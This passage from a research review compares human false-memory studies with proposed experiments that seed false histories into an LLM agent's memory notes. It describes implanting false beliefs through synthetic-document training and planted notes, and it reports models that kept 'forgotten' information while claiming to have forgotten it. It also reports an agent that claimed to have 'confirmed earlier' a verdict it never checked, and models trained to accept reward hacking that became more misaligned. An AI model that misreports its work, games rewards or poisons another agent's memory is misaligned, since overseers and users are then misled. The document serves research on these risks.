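Timing probably explains some of the disagreement. In *Correcting myths about stress and memory*, Marr, Otgaar and colleagues (2023) argue that stress tends to help people store an event but hinders recall. Many eyewitness studies test memory within minutes, while people are still stressed, so they mix the two effects. Marr and colleagues also cite a survey in which 78% of researchers who study basic memory processes agreed that stress during an event improves memory for it, compared with 32% of those who study eyewitnesses.

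Severe stress doesn't make people immune to false memories. *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events* (Morgan, Southwick and colleagues, 2013) reports a study of 861 US military personnel at a survival school. The training included a mock prison camp, where each trainee faced a half-hour interrogation with slaps and punches, followed by about 36 hours of isolation with little food or sleep. About an hour after the interrogation, a researcher handed some trainees a photograph of a different man while asking whether their interrogator had given them anything to eat. In some conditions, more than half of those shown a misleading photograph later identified the wrong man as their interrogator.

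This study is the closest experimental match to the "debility" that Farber and colleagues described in prisoners of war. But every group went through the camp, including the one that received no misinformation, so the study can't show whether hunger, tiredness or fear made the trainees easier to mislead. The evidence on hunger alone is even weaker than the evidence on stress.

One explanation of exhaustion seems to depend less on the human body. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* (2025) describes the idea that resisting an interrogator uses up a limited capacity for self-control. If so, any system with a limited capacity to resist pressure might wear down. However, 23 laboratories tested in 2016 whether a short, demanding task weakens self-control afterwards, and they found almost no effect. The task took only a few minutes at a computer, so hours of hostile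 questioning might still weaken self-control.

### Telling an agent that it is tired

A long session can make an agent less accurate. For example, GPT-4.1's false acceptances rose during Cao's memory test. This resembles fatigue, but leaving the agent idle overnight wouldn't help. Starting a new session would remove the long context.

Suppose an experimenter tells the used-car dealer's agent, "You haven't slept for two days." The agent may then write shorter replies and give in sooner when a customer argues. That would show that the model has learned how tired people behave, or how people write about them. Being told this wouldn't make the agent less alert, so the result wouldn't be evidence about exhaustion.

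The functional part of the sleep findings is easier to reproduce, because an experimenter can copy individual effects that tiredness may have without making the agent tired. If sleepless students were easier to mislead because they had stored the photographs badly, the experimenter could imitate this by deleting half of the agent's genuine entries about March before planting the gearbox story, then checking whether the story has more effect. Limiting how much the model may write before it answers would imitate hasty judgement.

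### Does recalling a memory make it changeable?

Neuroscientists call the strengthening of a new memory consolidation. Many once thought that a consolidated memory was stable. Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, challenged this with an experiment on rats:

1. They played a tone and gave the rat a shock, so that it learned to freeze at the tone.
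2. A day later they played the tone again without a shock, which reminded the rat.
3. Straight afterwards they injected a drug that blocks the making of proteins into the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear.
4. The next day they played the tone once more, and the rat froze much less than untreated rats.

The drug had no such effect if the rat hadn't heard the reminder, or if the injection came six hours after it. Recall therefore seemed to make the memory unstable for a while, until new proteins stabilised it again, a process called reconsolidation.

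Researchers can't inject such drugs into volunteers' brains, so most studies of people use new learning to disturb the old memory. Hupbach, Gomez and colleagues (2007), in *Reconsolidation of episodic memories*, had people learn a set of objects. Two days later, some people got a reminder of the first session before they learned a second set. When later asked to recall the first set, those who had been reminded mixed in more objects from the second. The mixing didn't appear when people were tested immediately after learning the second set, which fits a process that takes time.

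However, the reminder may simply have led people to associate both sets with the same occasion and so mix up which set an item came from. In 2011 Per Sederberg and colleagues reproduced the main results with a computer model that links items to the context in which they occur and has no reconsolidation step. If their explanation is right, the finding depends on how memory works rather than on the human body, and software that stores context in a similar way could show the same effect.

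Other human effects have failed to replicate. In 2003 Matthew Walker and colleagues reported that people who briefly rehearsed a finger-tapping sequence and then learned another got worse at the first. Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016), in *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation*, tried to repeat this four times with 64 people in total and never found the impairment. In three other experiments, which used sequences like phone numbers, recalling the old material seemed to protect it. These failures weaken the claim that people's memories can be rewritten whenever they recall them, but they don't undermine the drug experiments on rats.

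An agent that opens a note, revises it and saves it does something functionally similar, because using the memory creates a chance to change it. Zou's nightly rewriting is a looser match, since it ran on a schedule, whether or not the agent had used the notes. Neither case involves the chemistry, so a failure has different effects. A rat whose brain can't make the proteins seems to lose the memory. But if the dealer's agent opens the gearbox note and the software crashes before saving a revision, the old note will normally still be there. An agent's file also has no six-hour window, because anyone with permission can edit it at any time.

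### Writing a memory with light

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, changed a memory in mice by acting directly on brain cells, without using suggestion. They engineered the mice so that brain cells active during a chosen period would make a light-sensitive protein. A mouse explored a harmless box, and the cells active there made the protein. The next day, in a different box, the researchers shone light into the mouse's brain to reactivate those cells while shocking its feet. When the mouse returned to the harmless box, it froze more than control mice did, although it had never been shocked there. It showed no such fear in a third, unfamiliar box.

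The mouse had visited the box and had received shocks, so the researchers created a false link between two real experiences rather than a wholly invented event. They measured freezing, which doesn't show whether the mouse experienced remembering.

The mouse experiment used genes and light, but its principle does not depend on them. If a stored pattern guides behaviour, someone who changes the pattern can change the behaviour. Memory seeding relies on the same principle, but the dealer's agent has to read the planted note and can doubt it, whereas the mouse received no claim that it could reject. La Cava and Tagarelli came closer to the mouse experiment when they added the internal pattern for a good past directly to a model's processing. Further training on false documents also bypasses the notes, though the model still learns from text.

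### Who is easiest to mislead?

Psychologists have found few traits that reliably predict who will form false memories. In the experiment on sleepless students, scores on a test of working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, didn't predict false memories. In 2013 Lawrence Patihis and colleagues found that people who can remember what they did on almost any day of their adult lives were about as susceptible to false memories as everyone else.

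There may be no single trait that makes people prone to false memories. Like Bernstein's team, Ost, Blank and colleagues (2013) found in *False Memory ≠ False Memory* that people's errors in a misinformation experiment did not predict their errors on word lists. The average correlation among 120 people was −0.01.

Age matters more, but its effect depends on the task. In a 1993 review, Stephen Ceci and Maggie Bruck concluded that preschool children are more suggestible than older children and adults. Adolescents may be closer to adults. When Lo's team limited people to five hours in bed a night for a week, susceptibility to planted details rose about as much in 15- to 19-year-olds as in young adults. According to *European exonerations* (2026), young people and people with intellectual disabilities or mental illness are overrepresented among those wrongly convicted after false confessions.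 That could reflect compliance with the police as much as false memory.

The age difference is reversed for lists of related words. *Developmental Reversals in False Memory* (Brainerd, Reyna and Ceci, 2008) describes many experiments in which children falsely remember fewer unlisted words than adults do. A likely reason is that young children connect "bed", "rest" and "awake" less readily, so the list brings "sleep" to mind less often. Children's brains are also still developing, but this explanation requires only a difference in knowledge, and models can also differ in knowledge.

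The larger version of Qwen 2.5 was easier to argue out of correct answers than the smaller one, so small and large models don't correspond to children and adults. But if rich associations cause the errors on word lists, more knowledgeable models should make more of these errors. Cao's results fit this prediction, since GPT-4.1 accepted some of the missing words while two small models rejected them all. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from three models that also differed in how companies had trained them.

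## How should a memory-seeding experiment use these precedents?

A memory-seeding experiment should give copies of one agent different pasts and compare what they do. This comparison can show whether a false history changes the agent's choices, and it gives some evidence of why. It can also put an upper bound on the change, but only for the histories, model and test used.

### Five copies of the same agent

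Suppose an experimenter clears the notes of the used-car dealer's agent and makes five copies of it. Four copies get ten notes each, of equal length, and the fifth gets none. Each copy addresses a weakness of the human studies:

| Notes the copy gets | Example | Weakness in human studies |
|---|---|---|
| A false history of its own | "I told a buyer about a gearbox noise and lost the sale." | The "false" event may really have happened |
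| A neutral history | "I moved Tuesday's viewings to Wednesday." | The repeat of the mall study had no control group |
| A true history | Ten entries from the agent's log | Many of the true childhood stories were family favourites, so they differed from the false one in more than truth |
| The same false history, about another agent | "Another dealer's agent told a buyer about a gearbox noise and lost the sale." | Even students who rejected the egg-salad story ate less egg salad that day, so a story can have an effect without becoming part of someone's past |
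| None | An empty store | People can't leave their memories behind, so no human study has this baseline |

The choice of baseline can change the result. Hagar tested a note that the user was a Democrat. The note moved the agents' cited sources to the left by 0.035 points, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with no memory, which could have been chance. Compared with a neutral note that the user kept a houseplant, the shift was 0.05 points, which was unlikely to be chance. The experimenter should therefore pick the main comparison, usually the one with neutral notes, before seeing any results.

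True memories can change behaviour too. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that memories of harmless, genuine sessions can lead an agent to act unsafely in situations where those memories no longer apply. If copies of the agent with true histories change as much as copies with false ones, the effect doesn't depend on the history being false.

The copy with another agent's history needs clear labels. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) studied coding agents whose software had replaced older parts of their context with a summary. Some agents defended the summariser's negative verdict as their own conclusion, and one wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a claim that only the summariser had made. The summary did not show whose verdict it was. The experimenter should name the other agent in every note and check that the copy knows whose history it is reading. Yoshizawa and Kanai predict that if an agent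 treats a history as its own, changing the attribution should alter decisions that depend on its own past but not comparable decisions about another agent.

All four sets of notes should also reach the model equally often. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) describes a way to do this by inserting a fixed passage into the agent's context at chosen steps. This tests how the agent uses a memory, separately from how well the search step finds it. A second series of runs can include the search step. The analysis should count every run in that series, including those in which the search misses the note, because leaving those out would inflate the result, just as leaving out recruits who went home inflates a conversion rate.

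### Four outcomes

1. **Acceptance:** asked about 14 March, the agent treats the lost sale as a fact.
2. **Elaboration:** it adds details that neither its notes nor the dealer's files contain, such as the buyer's job.
3. **Choice in an unrelated task:** it writes the dealer a weekly report after giving a customer the wrong delivery date, and nobody tells it what to include. The planted notes are about faults in cars, so if the agent hides its own mistake, the history may have affected more than how it sells.
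4. **Persistence:** it repeats these tests after the experimenter retracts or deletes the false history.

Each test should use a fresh copy of the agent, because describing the lost sale in one test adds text about it to the context, which could influence the agent's choice in the next.

A memory-seeding experiment should test retraction and deletion separately. In people, a retraction can lower belief without removing the memory, as *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* found with false memories created by doctored videos. Asking an agent to forget something is also not the same as deleting it. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found that models kept information users had asked them to forget, even when they replied that they had forgotten it.

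*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) provides a model for the deletion test. In one experiment, an agent received a secret code, the software summarized the agent's memory, and the original message was then deleted. A single question recovered the code from a small Qwen model in about two-thirds of cases, while a matched agent that had never received the code never produced it. In another experiment, the code survived only as parts in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three models still rebuilt it in 62 to 99% of cases.

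These tests measure whether a fact survives. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes content that an agent can still read from leftover influence on its decisions. A seeding experiment therefore has to repeat both the weekly report and the questions about March after deletion.

### Fixing the rules before the first run

The dispute over the mall studies showed how much a result can depend on the coding rules, so the experimenter should write them down, with examples, before running anything. Adjusting a design afterwards is more tempting with agents than with people, because running another version takes seconds and costs pennies.

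*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much a researcher's choices can change the result of an experiment. Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it, in 2,430 versions of an experiment that varied the model, the prompt, the handling of outliers and other choices. Results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher could have picked a version to support almost any conclusion. Vaccaro recommends registering in advance the exact prompts, model versions, outcomes, exclusion rules and instructions to any AI judge. Researchers should also disclose how many prompts they tried while developing the experiment.

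Raters shouldn't know which copy wrote a reply. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), human raters scored participants' work without knowing which model the participants had used, how the researchers had described it to them, or what score an AI judge had given. AI judges need similar precautions. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) describes AI judges that gave higher ratings because their instructions included the average human score for each item. A report from the dealer's agent that mentions 14 March would reveal which copy wrote it, so someone other than the raters should remove such references before the rating begins.

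### What 100 runs of each copy can show

Suppose the experimenter runs three of the copies 100 times each and counts a value shift whenever the weekly report leaves out the wrong delivery date. The copy with the false history leaves it out in 30 runs, the copy with neutral notes in 12, and the copy with the other agent's history in 10.

Because 12% of reports left out the mistake even with neutral notes, the differences between copies are more informative than the raw rates. The 95% interval gives the range of true differences that would fit the results reasonably well:

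| Comparison | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own false history minus neutral notes | 30 − 12 = 18 | 7 to 29 | Does this history do more than ordinary notes would? |
| Own false history minus another agent's | 30 − 10 = 20 | 9 to 31 | Does it matter whose history it is? |
| Another agent's history minus neutral notes | 10 − 12 = −2 | −11 to 7 | Does the story have an effect when it is about someone else? |

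The false history almost certainly had some effect, but its size is uncertain. It also mattered whose history it was, though a model playing a role could make that distinction too. The results in the third row would fit a rise of 7 points or a fall of 11, so they don't rule out an effect from another agent's history.

The other two copies allow two more comparisons. Comparing the false history with the true one shows whether the invented past affects the agent more than its real past does. Comparing neutral notes with an empty store shows whether having any notes affects the agent.

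*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formula for such intervals can be unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, but here a method designed for smaller samples gives the same intervals to the nearest point. Repetition is a bigger problem. If the 100 runs consist of ten different reports written ten times each, they contain less information than 100 independent runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for groups of related questions can make the standard error more than three times as large. Tripling the margin in the first row would widen the interval to between −15 and 51, which is too wide to show much.

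A memory-seeding experiment should use many different tasks and give every copy of the agent the same ones. Hagar paired each run that had a memory with a run that had none but used the same model, question and order of search results. Pairing keeps differences between tasks from hiding the effect of the memory.

### How deep does the belief go?

An agent may repeat a planted story and even act on it, but drop it when first challenged. *Believe It or Not* proposes three tests of how deeply a model believes an implanted fact. Its main experiments tested Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false facts, including that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F).

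| Test | For the cake | For the dealer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fact generalise? | Ask for code to control a smart oven | Ask for advice to a new salesperson |
| Does it survive challenge? | Have another model argue against it for four turns | Question the lost sale for four turns |
| Does it resemble real knowledge inside the model? | Train a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity, then apply it to the cake claim | Apply a similar classifier to the claim about 14 March |

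The researchers implanted some facts by training the model further on synthetic documents. They supplied others in a prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The model used the prompted facts in related tasks but tended to abandon them under pressure. It kept most of the trained-in facts unless they were wildly implausible.

The evidence from the models' internals was mixed. An ordinary classifier tended to label both prompted and trained-in falsehoods as true. A stricter classifier, applied to a smaller model, looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. It could identify the prompted falsehoods and all but the most plausible trained-in ones.

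Planted notes reach a model as text, much as a prompt does, so the model's belief in them may collapse too. But most of the 24 facts contradicted something the model had learned in training, and nothing the dealer's agent learned in training contradicts a lost sale in March, so belief in the seeded story might survive better than belief in the cake fact did.

If the agent gives up the story, it may only be giving in to the argument. The experimenter can check by giving the same challenge to the copy that has the true history. If that copy abandons real events just as readily, the test is measuring compliance. Another useful comparison is a copy told to pretend that the sale took place. In *Believe It or Not*, models that were only pretending did well on direct questions but badly when the researchers also told them to scrutinise their reasoning.

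Even a belief that passes behavioural tests may not affect later learning as expected. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task) as acceptable. The model then defended this view in debates and applied it in related situations. Further training taught it to reward hack, which can make a model misbehave more broadly. A prompt calling reward hacking acceptable prevented the broader misbehaviour, but the implanted belief didn't. Models trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 on misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for reward hackers trained without the documents or the prompt. Behavioural tests can therefore miss how an implanted belief will affect later training, which matters particularly if developers later train an agent on its own notes.

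### What would no shifts in 60 runs prove?

Suppose a test finds no value shifts in 60 independent runs. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-p)^{60}$. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a quick way to estimate the highest likely rate of a complication they haven't yet seen. With more than 30 cases, that limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. For 60 cases it is 3/60, so the true rate is unlikely to be above about 5%.

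The calculation is valid only if the runs are independent. If the 60 runs are six histories tested ten times each, and runs of the same history nearly always agree, the experiment has closer to six observations than 60, and the limit for six is 39%.

The limit also depends on the test detecting every shift. If raters miss half of them, it doubles to about 10%. Scoring software can miss them too. Saleh and colleagues found that their scoring program had counted some replies containing the secret code as failures, because it expected a different format from the one they had requested. One check is to give a copy of the agent a direct order to hide mistakes. If the test finds no change even then, finding none after seeding is only weak evidence that the seeding had no effect.

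A count of zero is also possible only if the behaviour is absent without seeding. In the weekly report example, the neutral copy left out the mistake in 12 runs, so the experimenter has to put a limit on the difference between the seeded and neutral copies instead. The results would still be consistent with an increase of up to 29 points, so they offer little reassurance.

### What the bound leaves out

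Human studies can't establish how far false memories could change people, because ethics limits what researchers may try. Researchers mostly plant mild events, and psychologists' professional associations require them to debrief participants afterwards. Even a mild event carries some risk. Greene and colleagues point out that someone who comes to remember a parent losing them in a shop might trust that parent less. Nash, Berkowitz and Roche (2016), in *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories*, asked people about a fictional therapy that planted false memories to encourage healthy habits. Reactions ranged from "abject horror to unqualified enthusiasm".

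According to *False Memories and Free Speech*, several memory researchers assume that the suggestion used in implantation experiments is weaker than the pressure some people face in real life, though others disagree. If it is weaker, the experiments' success rates may underestimate what stronger suggestion could do.

An experimenter can push an agent much harder than a human subject, but there may always be a stronger method than the one tested. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models traded shares for profit while messages urged them to favour low-emission companies. All except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when other models took over sessions in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. An upper bound on drift based on the messages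 alone would have been too low for these two models.

A bound is more convincing if researchers have searched for the most effective history. They could refine the seeded histories over several attempts, as Dabas and colleagues did with their scenarios, and then test the best ones on new tasks. The bound would apply only to the model tested, so a new release would need its own.

It would also miss another kind of slow change. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how biases that build up in memory can move an agent away from its original instructions. Notes that an experimenter writes in an afternoon have not been through a year of rewriting. To detect such changes, the experimenter would have to let the agent work and update its notes over many sessions, measuring the same outcomes along the way.
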